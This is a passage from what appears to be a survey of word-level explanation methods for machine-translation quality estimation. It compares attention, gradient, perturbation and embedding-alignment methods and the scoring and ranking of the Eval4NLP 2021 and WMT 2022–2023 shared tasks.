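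A second choice is how bad a translation has to be to be included. For their main results, Fomicheva and colleagues used a DA limit of 70, which left 438 of 1,000 Romanian–English translations. They also reported results for every translation with at least one error label, which left 714. The Eval4NLP organisers used all translations that annotators rated as less than perfect, which ranged from 65 percent of the German–Chinese set to 90 percent of the Russian–German set.

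Including the better translations lowers the raw scores. For Romanian–English, the recall of integrated gradients falls from 0.62 to 0.54. But random recall falls by the same amount, from 0.33 to 0.25, because errors are rarer in the larger set. The corrected score falls only from 0.43 to 0.39, and AUC from 0.75 to 0.73. So two studies that filter their sentences differently can report quite different scores for equally good explanations.

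Both filters use human judgements, but the argument behind the test is about translations the *model* scores low. If people rated a translation 50 but the model scored it highly, the attribution explains that high score, so there is little reason to expect it to highlight errors. This must happen more often for Estonian and Nepali, where the models predicted human ratings less well. Filtering by the predicted score as well would be an easy improvement.

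### From scores to a ranking

The Eval4NLP task description listed AUC and the area under the precision–recall curve (AP) as the main metrics, and the organisers later added recall at top-K. They ranked the entries by each metric and averaged the three ranks. For Estonian–English, the team Gringham from the Technical University of Darmstadt had a higher AUC than the entry that Treviso and colleagues built without word labels (0.84 against 0.82), but a lower AP and recall. Gringham ranked 4th, 5th and 5th on the three metrics, an average of 4.7, while Treviso and colleagues ranked 5th, 4th and 4th, an average of 4.3.

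When ranks are averaged, a third entry can change how two others compare. In the Russian–German results, the same two entries tied at 4.3. Gringham ranked third by AUC and fifth by AP and recall, while Treviso and colleagues ranked fifth by AUC and fourth by the other two metrics. An entry from Charles University in Prague ranked between them on AUC but above both on AP and recall. Without that entry, Gringham would average 3.7 and Treviso and colleagues 3.3, breaking the tie.

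WMT avoided this problem in 2022 by ranking teams on recall at top-K alone. Zerva and colleagues explain that a single main metric avoids confusion and the possible side effects of combining three, and that recall had seemed to separate the Eval4NLP entries best. The second reason is weaker, because a metric can spread entries out without putting them in a better order. The choice hardly affected the 2022 results, where AP ranked the teams identically and AUC would have changed the winner only for English–Japanese. WMT's *Task 2*, the official task description, also rules out using the accuracy of the sentence scores in the ranking, so a team could win with a model that scored sentences poorly, as long as its word scores matched the labels.

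Two systems' average scores may differ only because of which sentences happened to be tested. Both competitions checked for this by comparing systems sentence by sentence. For each metric, the Eval4NLP organisers used a paired t-test, which divides the mean difference between two systems by its standard error. Zerva and colleagues used randomisation tests, which typically swap the two systems' scores on a random selection of sentences, recompute the difference, and repeat this many times. If swapping often produces a difference as large as the real one, the real difference is not significant. Zerva and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, for example, each would need a p-value below about 0.008.

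The size of a gap between two systems' scores does not reliably show whether it is significant. At WMT 2022, a gap in recall of 0.021 between the top two teams was significant for Khmer–English, but one of 0.037 was not for English–Marathi. The lower error rate in Marathi may be part of the reason, because when a sentence has only one or two errors, recall moves in steps of 1 or 0.5, and the differences between systems vary more from sentence to sentence. These tests also treat the labels as fixed, so a significant difference could disappear if another translator made the corrections.

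The tests pair the systems' scores on each sentence, but the rankings compare averages, which lose the pairing. Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, propose ranking by the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each system a strength $\lambda$ and estimates the probability that system A scores higher than system B on a given sentence as

$$P(A > B) = \frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A + \lambda_B}.$$

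With only two methods, each method's strength is the number of sentences it wins. Suppose method A has an AP of 0.60 on four sentences and 0.10 on a fifth, while method B has 0.55 on the same four and 0.60 on the fifth. B has the higher mean, 0.56 against 0.50, but A wins four of the five sentences, so its estimated chance of beating B is 0.8.

Peyrard and colleagues re-ranked systems in 296 evaluations of translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. The choice between the mean, the median and Bradley–Terry changed which system came first in about 30 percent of them. They argue that anyone who trusts the mean over Bradley–Terry when the two disagree must believe that the better system does worse on most of the test sentences. That belief may be reasonable for explanations, because a method that is slightly better on most sentences but occasionally misses the error and highlights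 only correct words may be worse for someone who relies on it.

The Eval4NLP organisers, two of whom also wrote that paper, listed ranking by averages as a limitation of their competition and planned to use Bradley–Terry in future. WMT 2022 still ranked by average recall. Bradley–Terry would work less well with recall at top-K than with AP or AUC, because recall can take only a few values in a sentence with one or two errors, so many comparisons would tie.

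## Comparisons of methods on the same quality model

When several attribution methods are run on the same quality model and the same sentences, the model relied on the same words in every case, so any difference in the methods' scores must come from the methods or their settings. Three studies of models from 2021 to 2023 made such comparisons. Fomicheva and colleagues compared four methods, Treviso and colleagues compared nine, and *The Inside Story* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) compared another four. The models all build on XLM-R, so the results may not carry over to newer ones such as MetricX-25.

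Attention-based methods usually match the error labels best, but their lead is sometimes small, and much of it depends on how the experimenter chose the layer and attention head.

### Attention and integrated gradients

Fomicheva and colleagues compared attention, integrated gradients, the information bottleneck and LIME on models fine-tuned from the twelve-layer XLM-R to predict DA ratings. They averaged attention weights across all the heads in a layer. Layers 9 to 11 gave the best results, and the figures below are for layer 10. LIME has no layer to choose because it removes words from the text itself. The table covers translations that people rated below 70, and "Top-1" is accuracy at top-1.

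| Method | Romanian AUC | Estonian AUC | Nepali AUC | Romanian top-1 | Estonian top-1 | Nepali top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Random scores | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
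| Translation system's word probabilities | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Supervised word model | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

(The 2021 preprint by Fomicheva and colleagues labels the LIME results "Random" in its main table, which makes chance performance look better than it is.)

The supervised word model was trained on post-editing labels like those in the test, so it shows how much room for improvement the attribution methods have. The best attribution method trails it in AUC by 0.09 for Romanian, 0.13 for Nepali and 0.18 for Estonian. Fomicheva and colleagues point out that the gap is smallest for Romanian, where the quality model predicted human ratings best. The quality model's accuracy can't fully explain the differences between languages, because the Estonian and Nepali models predicted ratings equally well.

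The translation system's word probabilities, which involve no quality model, match or beat the information bottleneck and LIME in AUC for every language pair. Someone who has access to the translation system and only wants to find errors would gain little from these two weaker methods.

The order of the top two methods depends on the metric. Attention has the higher AUC for Romanian and Nepali, but integrated gradients more often ranks an error first in all three language pairs. The difference is greatest for Estonian, where attention's top-ranked word is an error in 52 percent of sentences, the lowest figure of the four methods, although its AUC is nearly the highest. LIME's top-ranked word is an error in 65 percent of Estonian sentences, although its AUC is only 0.56.

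This can happen if a method often gives its highest score to one correct token and ranks the rest well. Attention might do this with punctuation, since Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's attention weights on full stops and commas are very large.

The Estonian difference of 0.20 in accuracy at top-1 is too large to be due to chance in the choice of test sentences. Its standard error is about 0.03, based on 640 sentences and treating the two methods' results as independent. The Romanian difference of 0.04, from 438 sentences, could easily be due to chance.

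### Changing the training target

Fomicheva and colleagues also trained models to predict HTER instead of DA. They tested both kinds of model on every translation with at least one labelled error, a larger set than the one above. The table gives AUC.

| Method | Romanian, DA | Romanian, HTER | Estonian, DA | Estonian, HTER | Nepali, DA | Nepali, HTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
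| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

For Estonian, integrated gradients leads attention by 0.01 when the model predicts DA and trails it by 0.03 when the model predicts HTER, with the same network design, sentences and labels. A lead of 0.01 is effectively a tie, particularly with a single set of labels. The reversal is clearer for Romanian, where LIME trails the information bottleneck by 0.08 with DA and leads it by 0.08 with HTER.

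The reversal for Estonian also depends on the metric. With the HTER model, attention leads in AUC, but the two methods tie on AP at 0.59, and integrated gradients is still ahead on accuracy at top-1, by 0.66 to 0.58. Across all nine comparisons of the two methods, including those in the main results, attention has the higher AUC in seven, and integrated gradients has the higher accuracy at top-1 in eight and ties in the ninth. The nine comparisons are not independent, because some share a model and many of the same sentences.

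Fomicheva and colleagues report that explanations are more accurate for the DA models than for the HTER models, even though HTER and the word labels come from the same corrections. Their figures support this only for attention, integrated gradients and the information bottleneck in Romanian and Nepali. In Estonian, all four methods match the labels better with the HTER model, and LIME does so in every language pair.

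For Nepali, the HTER model may be worse, since its scores correlated with human scores at only 0.51, compared with 0.66 for the DA model. For Estonian, the HTER model was slightly less accurate (0.62 against 0.66), yet its explanations matched the labels better. Fomicheva and colleagues give no results for repeated training runs, so part of the effect could come from randomness in training rather than the training target.

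### Choosing a layer and a head

Treviso and colleagues used the larger XLM-R and trained one model on the DA ratings of all the language pairs in MLQE-PE. The table gives the AUC of their nine methods on validation sentences with errors. For methods that require choosing a layer or a head, it gives the AUC for the best one.

| Method | Romanian–English, translation | Estonian–English, translation | Romanian–English, source |
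|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × length of value vector | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Attention between source and translation only | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Gradient × output of the attention heads | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × hidden state | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
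| Rationalizer | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The ranking of methods is practically the same in both language pairs for words in the translation. It changes for words in the source, where leave-one-out rises from seventh place to fifth and overtakes integrated gradients. Fomicheva and colleagues' comparison ignores the source, so it would not show this change.

Treviso and colleagues could pick the best of 384 heads for the attention methods, but only the best of about two dozen layers for integrated gradients, and they had no such choice for LIME. They picked the heads using the same labelled sentences as in the comparison, which favours the method with the most options.

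The performance of plain attention depends heavily on the choice of head. In layer 18 (counting from 0), single heads have AUCs from 0.45 to 0.79 for Romanian–English. The average of all the layer's heads is 0.74, which is the highest of any layer but lower than the 0.76 of gradient × attention output. Plain attention therefore beats that gradient method only if someone uses error labels to find a good head.

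However, the best head probably didn't rank first by chance. Head 3 in layer 18 gives the best plain attention scores for both Romanian–English and Estonian–English. If its success came from noise in the Romanian labels, it would be unlikely to rank first among 384 heads on Estonian–English too.

Performance also falls off quickly away from the best layers. With all heads averaged, the AUC is 0.67 at layer 17, 0.74 at layer 18, 0.73 at layer 19, and 0.58 at layer 20. By the last layer it is 0.52, hardly above chance. Anyone who used the last layer by default would conclude that attention is useless for this task.

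The best layer also differs between models. Treviso and colleagues trained a second version of the same network that had first been trained on ratings from WMT's metrics competitions. With attention × length of value vector, the second version's best head was in layer 23 for Romanian–English and layer 21 for Estonian–English, compared with layers 18 and 19 in the first version. The two networks have the same size and shape, so the difference comes from their training.

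In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained the twelve-layer XLM-R on six language pairs from MLQE-PE and compared several gradient and attention methods on translations with errors. Their results help show how much of attention's lead would remain without labels to guide these choices. The AUCs below are for words in the translation, averaged over the language pairs.

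| Method | AUC | Uses error labels to choose? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, best head | 0.66 | Yes |
| Attention, best layer | 0.65 | Yes |
| Attention, learned weights for the heads | 0.60 | No |
| Attention, average of all layers | 0.59 | No |
| Length of the gradient vector | 0.59 | No |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | No |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | No |
| Attention, last layer | 0.50 | No |

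Without labels, averaged attention performs only as well as the length of the gradient vector. Using labels to choose the best layer raises attention's AUC by about 0.06, and by more for some language pairs. It rises from 0.55 to 0.68 for Nepali–English and from 0.52 to 0.64 for English–Chinese.

The learned weights in the third row come from *Learning to Scaffold*, in which Fernandes and colleagues train a second network, the student, to imitate the quality model with the help of its explanations. They adjust the weight of each attention head so that the explanations help the student as much as possible, without using the error labels. On translation words, the learned weights barely improve on a plain average, with an AUC of 0.60 against 0.59. On source words, they raise the AUC from 0.62 to 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 for the length of the gradient vector.

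The finding that some heads pick out errors well still stands, but these results mean that "attention" in such a comparison is often attention plus a search with human labels. Fomicheva and colleagues chose the layer on separate development data, which is cleaner than Treviso and colleagues' procedure, but this too required labels.

### Combining attention with gradients

Several of the strongest methods multiply attention by another quantity. Treviso and colleagues scaled it by the length of the value vector, which brought a modest improvement. For head 3 in layer 18, the AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.81 in Romanian–English and from 0.71 to 0.73 in Estonian–English.

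Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, replaced the length of the value vector with the length of its gradient. If $v_j$ is the value vector at position $j$ in one head, the score becomes

$$\alpha_{ij}\left\lVert \frac{\partial M}{\partial v_j} \right\rVert.$$

A token now gets a high attribution score if the head places a large weight on it and a small change in its value vector would change the quality score considerably. Like plain attention, the attribution score has no sign.

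They chose the heads on one half of the development data and tested them on the other, about 500 sentences per language pair. They measured performance by the average of AUC, AP and recall at top-K. They report that with InfoXLM, a relative of XLM-R, the new method beats the old one on both kinds of data. But on the five language pairs with DA ratings, the averages are practically tied at 0.563 and 0.562. The new method did better for Khmer and Pashto and worse for Japanese and Marathi. It did better on all three language pairs with MQM annotations, averaging 0.524 against 0.510.

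Other choices affected the averages more than the formula did. When the CometKiwi team kept the new method but replaced InfoXLM with RemBERT, another multilingual network, the average rose to 0.577 on the DA pairs and fell to 0.485 on the MQM pairs. Combining several good heads and layers, instead of using one head, raised the InfoXLM averages to 0.588 on the DA pairs and 0.563 on the MQM pairs. Two studies that used different networks and numbers of heads could therefore rank the two formulas in opposite orders without either having made a mistake.

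### Metrics that read a reference translation

The models in *The Inside Story* are COMET and three versions of UniTE, all neural metrics that score translations. Three of the four use a human reference translation, so they are not quality estimation models in the strict sense. The fourth, a version of UniTE that uses only the source and the translation, works much like TransQuest. Rei and colleagues trained UniTE on the same data as COMET, about a million DA ratings, to make the metrics comparable.

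They tested four methods:

- **Embedding alignment** compares the vector of each word in the translation with those of the words in the source or reference, and takes the closest match. A word with no close match is a likely error.
- **Gradient length** measures how steeply the score changes with the word's input embedding.
- **Attention** averages the five best heads.
- **Attention × gradient** is the CometKiwi method, again with the five best heads.

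The labels came from expert MQM annotations of news and TED talks in English–German, English–Russian and Chinese–English, made for WMT's 2021 evaluation. The table gives the AUC averaged over the three language pairs. For COMET, it uses the better-performing reference version of embedding alignment.

| Method | UniTE, source only | UniTE, reference only | UniTE, both | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
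| Attention × gradient | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Attention | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Embedding alignment | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Gradient length | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Attention × gradient ranks first for every version of UniTE, but embedding alignment ranks first for COMET. Rei and colleagues attribute this difference to how the two metrics process sentences. UniTE processes its input sentences together, so attention can link a word in the translation to its counterpart in the source or reference. COMET's attention can't make these links because it processes each sentence separately and compares only the resulting sentence vectors.

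On COMET, embedding alignment has the higher average AUC because of its large lead in Chinese–English (0.70 against 0.63), but attention × gradient is ahead for English–German (0.71 against 0.69) and English–Russian (0.66 against 0.65). Embedding alignment has a more consistent lead in recall at top-K, where it is ahead in all three language pairs and averages 0.35 against 0.30.

Embedding alignment does not use the score it is supposed to explain. Rei and colleagues applied the same calculation to XLM-R before any training on human ratings and got an average AUC of 0.66, only slightly below the 0.68 for COMET. Nearly all of the method's success therefore comes from XLM-R's general language pretraining. The method detects errors well, but it is doubtful that it shows how COMET reached its score.

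### Synthetic critical errors

The MQM translations are mostly good, and few of their errors are serious. To test the methods on serious errors, Rei and colleagues used a program called SMAUG to corrupt correct Chinese–English translations. This produced 2,609 translations, each with one of four kinds of error: a changed name, a reversed meaning, a wrong number or invented content. In one, a peace initiative proposed by Vietnam became one proposed by Russia. In another, a decision expected to "greatly affect" Spain's tourism industry became one expected to "greatly benefit" it.

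These errors were easier to locate from the explanations than the ones in the MQM data, with recall at top-K up to nearly 30 percent higher for some kinds. Invented content was the easiest to locate for every metric, which Rei and colleagues take as a sign that the metrics detect and penalise it.

Some of that advantage may come from the length of the insertions. In one example, SMAUG turned a 14-word sentence into a 26-word one, so nearly half of the words are additions and random scores would have an expected recall of about 0.46. In the sentence about the peace initiative, "Russia" is the only error among 11 words, and random scores would have an expected recall of 0.09. Recall is therefore hard to compare across different kinds of error without correcting for chance.

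Explanations of COMET were worse than those of UniTE at finding changed names, reversed meanings and wrong numbers. Rei and colleagues suggest that COMET overlooks such local errors because it processes each sentence separately, and cite other research that found the same weakness.

The experiment alone can't establish this, because the attribution method changed along with the metric. Rei and colleagues used the best method for each metric, embedding alignment for COMET and attention × gradient for UniTE. Different numbers may have similar vectors, so embedding alignment could miss a wrong number even if COMET's score had dropped sharply. Applying attention × gradient to both metrics would help separate the two explanations, as would checking how far the scores fell.

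### How stable the order is

Attention from a well-chosen layer or head has a higher AUC than LIME and the information bottleneck in every comparison by Fomicheva and colleagues. It also beats LIME and leave-one-out in both language pairs tested by Treviso and colleagues, and it beats gradient length on average for all four metrics tested by Rei and colleagues. This part of the ranking holds across different models, languages, training targets and sources of labels.

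The ranking of the weaker methods is less certain. LIME does poorly on the DA models, but on the Estonian HTER model its AUC (0.64) is close to that of integrated gradients (0.66). Eksi, Gelbing and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Errors in Machine Translation*, found that gradient methods using absolute values worked about as well as popular perturbation methods and took less time. The choice between gradient and perturbation methods may therefore depend on speed and access to the model's weights.

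The language pair can affect the AUC as much as the method does. For attention × length of value vector, the AUC is 0.07 lower on Estonian–English than on Romanian–English, a larger difference than that between this method and gradient × attention output on either pair. Methods should therefore be compared using AUCs from the same language pair.

Results for integrated gradients vary most between studies. On Romanian–English translations with errors, using post-editing labels, its AUC is 0.73 in Fomicheva et al., 0.66 in Treviso et al. and 0.59 in Fernandes et al. Attention averaged over the heads of a good layer reaches 0.76, 0.74 and 0.76 in the same studies. The gap between the two methods therefore ranges from 0.03 to 0.17, almost entirely because the integrated gradients results differ.

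The three studies used different models and test sentences, but those differences should have affected attention too. Differences in how the researchers implemented integrated gradients are a more likely cause. Treviso and colleagues, for instance, rescaled the gradients before adding them up. A low score for integrated gradients in one of these studies may reflect that implementation more than the method in general.

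## Open competitions and direct error detection

Two competitions, Eval4NLP in 2021 and a task at WMT in 2022, used error labels to rank explanations from different teams. Each team chose its own quality model and its own way of scoring words, so a difference between two entries may come from either. Several of the strongest entries were not attribution methods.

### Eval4NLP 2021

Six teams competed at Eval4NLP (a seventh withdrew after the competition ended). For each translation, they had to predict a sentence score and score every word by how much it explained the rating. Teams in the constrained track could train on human ratings of whole sentences but not on word labels, while those in the unconstrained track could use any word-level data. Fomicheva and colleagues, who organised the competition, describe the entries.

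IST-Unbabel, a team from Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon and Unbabel, entered both tracks. Its constrained entry used attention scaled by the length of the value vectors, the method that had done best in the team's own tests. For the unconstrained track, the team also trained its model on the word labels in MLQE-PE.

Gringham, from the Technical University of Darmstadt, used embedding alignment, which treats a word as a likely error if no word in the other sentence has a similar vector. The metric computes its sentence score from the same similarities, so the explanation requires no separate method.

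HeyTUDa, also from Darmstadt, started from TransQuest and tried three perturbation methods and three gradient methods. According to the organisers, its final entry combined gradient methods and computed the gradients at the embedding layer. CLIP-UMD, from the University of Maryland, averaged two sets of word scores, one from LIME applied to TransQuest and the other from a network trained to detect differences in meaning that software had introduced into translations. CUNI-Prague, from Charles University, trained XLM-R on word labels and sentence scores in the unconstrained track.

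The overall winner was NICT-Kyoto, from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. It entered the constrained track but made its own word labels, as Rubino, Fujita and Marie describe in *Error Identification for Machine Translation with Metric Embedding and Attention*. For each language pair, they collected 19.5 to 42.1 million sentences with existing translations, machine-translated the source sentences, and compared the output with the existing translations. They labeled words that didn't match as BAD, much as in post-editing. The available German–Chinese text seemed too poor, so they started from Chinese sentences and machine-translated them into English and then German.

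Their network learned from these labels and from three automatic scores that measure how much the two translations overlap. Each automatic score has its own learned vector, which places an attention weight between 0 and 1 on every word. The weights need not add up to 1, so any number of words can get a high weight. A final layer then combines the attention with the hidden state:

$$y_i = w^\top\,[\bar\alpha_{1,i}, \ldots, \bar\alpha_{g,i}, h_i].$$

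Here $y_i$ is the error score of word $i$, $\bar\alpha_{m,i}$ is the attention on that word for automatic score $m$, combined over the heads, and $h_i$ is XLM-R's last hidden state at that word. Since $h_i$ contains 1,024 numbers and $g$ is only 3 or 4, the layer could detect errors mainly from the hidden state and make little use of the attention. Rubino and colleagues also show examples in which the attention for individual automatic scores does not match the human marks. NICT-Kyoto's success is therefore weak evidence for attention as an explanation, although the organisers group the entry with IST-Unbabel's as attention-based.

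The synthetic labels mattered far more than the human ratings. On the validation data, Rubino and colleagues report an AUC of 0.904 for Estonian–English and 0.950 for Romanian–English. Without the synthetic pretraining, these fell to 0.631 and 0.573. Without the human ratings, single models still reached 0.875 and 0.925. (The figures without pretraining say little about attention, since by the published formulas nothing would then train $w$.)

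The team also used different criteria to select its models for word scores and for sentence scores, so the word scores may not have come from the same networks as the sentence scores they were supposed to explain.

The table gives the AUC for words in the translation. The last three rows are the organisers' baselines. XMoverScore is the kind of metric that Gringham used.

| Entry | Word-level training | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
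|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICT-Kyoto | Synthetic labels | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, unconstrained | Yes | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| CUNI-Prague | Yes | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| IST-Unbabel, constrained | None | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gringham | None | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| CLIP-UMD | Synthetic differences in meaning | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| HeyTUDa | None | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
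| LIME on TransQuest | None | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| SHAP on XMoverScore | None | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Random scores | None | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

NICT-Kyoto ranked first on every language pair except Estonian–English, where IST-Unbabel's unconstrained entry won. Among entries without word-level training, IST-Unbabel's attention-based entry did best overall, although Gringham tied with it on Russian–German.

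The Romanian–English results come closest to a controlled comparison of attribution methods, because IST-Unbabel's constrained entry, HeyTUDa and the LIME baseline all explained models whose sentence scores correlated with human ratings at 0.90. A difference in the models' accuracy therefore cannot explain why their word scores had AUCs of 0.88, 0.68 and 0.63 respectively. The organisers suggest that HeyTUDa did poorly because the embeddings contain no context, the same reason Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras gave for using hidden states. HeyTUDa's result fits this explanation but does not test it, because IST-Unbabel used a different method as well as a different layer.

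Gringham and the SHAP baseline both started from metrics that compare word vectors. Gringham used the similarities directly as its explanation, while the baseline removed words and measured the effect on the score. Gringham's AUC for Romanian–English was 0.20 higher, which the organisers attribute to its explanation being built into the metric. However, Gringham's sentence scores were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.70, so part of the AUC difference may come from a better metric.

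On source words, IST-Unbabel's constrained entry had an AUC of 0.86 for both language pairs with English translations. LIME on TransQuest was near chance, at 0.54 for Estonian and 0.48 for Romanian, so it gave users almost no help in finding the source words that caused translation errors.

### Language pairs without training data

MLQE-PE has ratings for Estonian–English and Romanian–English but none for Russian–German or German–Chinese, so teams had to rely on models trained on other languages for the last two. Nearly every entry did worse on these two pairs. The AUC of IST-Unbabel's attention was 0.88 on Romanian–English, 0.75 on Russian–German and 0.68 on German–Chinese. The correlation of its sentence scores with human ratings was 0.90, 0.64 and 0.33 on the same three pairs.

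Entries trained on human word labels lost even more. CUNI-Prague's AUC fell from 0.94 on Romanian–English to 0.61 on German–Chinese. On German–Chinese, IST-Unbabel's attention-based entry ranked above the same team's entry trained on word labels because it had higher average precision (0.50 against 0.47) and recall at top-K (0.37 against 0.34). Labels from other language pairs were therefore of limited help, at least on this pair.

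LIME on TransQuest scored below chance on both language pairs. Its AUC for Russian–German was 0.40, which means it tended to give the errors lower scores than the correct words.

NICT-Kyoto's AUC on Russian–German was 0.93, about as high as on the pairs with ratings, but the team had made 19.5 million labelled sentences to train on for this pair. Its sentence scores were much less accurate than on Romanian–English, with a correlation of 0.68 against 0.92. On German–Chinese, the correlation was only 0.29 but the AUC for words was still 0.85, so a system can evidently locate errors well even when it scores sentences badly.

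German–Chinese was difficult for other reasons too. The organisers note that its annotator agreement was among the lowest and that many of its translations were good. The drop in scores on this pair therefore reflects both missing training data and different test data.

### The WMT 2022 explanation task

WMT ran a similar task the next year with nine language pairs. It banned any word-level training signal, "whether they are from natural or synthetic data", a rule that would have excluded NICT-Kyoto's method. Three teams took part. IST-Unbabel entered all nine pairs, HW-TSC (Huawei's translation centre, with Nanjing University) entered eight, and UT-QE (University of Tehran) entered two.

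IST-Unbabel's entry belonged to CometKiwi, the team's family of quality models. It multiplied attention weights by the length of the value vectors' gradients and combined several heads and layers. Rei and colleagues also added a component called Head Mix, which learns how much each head should contribute to the vector used for the sentence score:

$$H = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \beta_\ell \sum_h \gamma_{\ell,h}\, h_{\ell,h}.$$

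In this formula, $h_{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $\beta_\ell$ is the weight of the layer and $\gamma_{\ell,h}$ is the weight of the head within it. The model learns these weights together with the rest of the network. In the sparse version, many of them can become exactly zero. Heads with large weights might give good explanations, in which case error labels would not be needed to find those heads. The gains were small and inconsistent. With InfoXLM and no combination of explanations, the sparse version raised the average of the three metrics from 0.563 to 0.569 on the pairs with DA ratings but lowered it from 0.524 to 0.515 on the pairs with MQM labels.

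For the final entry, Rei and colleagues averaged the five heads and layers that best matched the error labels on the development data. They used these word labels to choose which explanations to submit, but not to train the model. English–Yoruba had no development data, so for that pair they used the heads they had selected most often for the other pairs.

HW-TSC also used embedding alignment, with the encoder it had trained for quality estimation. The error score of a translated word is its highest cosine similarity to any source word, with the sign reversed:

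$$a_j = -\max_i \cos(h^T_j, h^S_i).$$

The formula does not use the layer that computes the sentence score, so two models with the same encoder but different output layers would get identical explanations. UT-QE used the same idea and also tried fine-tuning XLM-R on pairs of matching words, so that a word and its translation would have more similar vectors.

The table gives the recall at top-K that Zerva and colleagues reported. Their baseline used LIME to explain the quality model OpenKiwi.

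| Language pair | Source of labels | IST-Unbabel | HW-TSC | LIME on OpenKiwi | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | Post-editing | 0.561 | 0.536 | 0.417 | 0.363 |
| English–Japanese | Post-editing | 0.466 | 0.462 | 0.367 | 0.336 |
| English–Marathi | Post-editing | 0.317 | 0.280 | 0.194 | 0.167 |
| Khmer–English | Post-editing | 0.665 | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.565 |
| Pashto–English | Post-editing | 0.672 | 0.715 | 0.615 | 0.614 |
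| English–German | MQM | 0.365 | 0.252 | 0.074 | 0.124 |
| English–Russian | MQM | 0.390 | 0.313 | 0.135 | 0.148 |
| Chinese–English | MQM | 0.379 | 0.220 | 0.048 | 0.093 |
| English–Yoruba | Highlighting | 0.234 | – | 0.111 | 0.144 |

UT-QE reached 0.622 for Khmer–English and 0.668 for Pashto–English, below both other teams.

IST-Unbabel had the highest recall on seven pairs, including Yoruba, where it had no competitor, and HW-TSC had the highest on two. Of the eight pairs that both teams entered, IST-Unbabel was significantly better on three and HW-TSC on two, with no significant difference on the other three. IST-Unbabel's largest leads were on the three pairs with MQM labels. The gap between the teams was smaller on every pair with post-editing labels. The type of label may have affected this pattern as much as the languages did.

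Across the nine language pairs, there is no clear link between accurate sentence scores and good explanations. Zerva and colleagues suggest that the two go together, since the winning systems did well at both on Khmer–English and badly at both on English–Yoruba. However, the high recall on Khmer–English mostly reflects its high error rate. After a correction for chance, the best recall is 0.28 for Khmer–English and 0.11 for English–Yoruba, but Chinese–English has the highest at 0.32, even though its sentence scores were among the least accurate.

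The LIME baseline did worst. It significantly beat random scores only for Czech and Japanese, and its recall was below random on all three language pairs with MQM labels and on Yoruba. Zerva and colleagues conclude that applying LIME directly to a fairly good quality-estimation model may not give plausible explanations.

LIME may do so badly because it measures how the score changes when words are removed. If a mostly correct translation contains one wrong noun, removing the noun leaves a gap, which may lower the score further. After the sign reversal, the wrong noun would then look harmless. This would hurt LIME most on good translations with few errors, such as those in the MQM data. LIME could therefore do badly at finding errors even if it correctly reported the effect of removing words. The results don't test this explanation, and part of the small deficit on English–Russian could come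 from noise in the random baseline.

### Systems that mark errors themselves

WMT dropped the explanation task after one year. *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Blain, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which teams instead had to find error spans and label each one as minor or major. Teams could train on span labels, and the spans did not have to explain a sentence score.

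Such systems are often span taggers. HW-TSC's 2023 entry, for example, classified each token of the translation as correct, a minor error or a major error. HW-TSC gave the sentence score zero weight in training, so the system learned no sentence score to explain. The organisers' baseline labelled tokens as OK or BAD, joined neighbouring BAD tokens into a span, and marked every span as a major error.

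The Unbabel–IST team entered xCOMET, a tagger that also computes a quality score. It was trained on both tasks together, using translations with human references, but it can run without a reference. For the competition, the team gave xCOMET a machine-made reference and relied on that reference more when another quality model rated it highly.

NJUNLP, from Nanjing University and Huawei, used synthetic labels, as NICT-Kyoto had. It replaced words in correct translations with words sampled from a translation model, picking less probable words to imitate more serious errors. It trained on this synthetic data first and then on real annotations.

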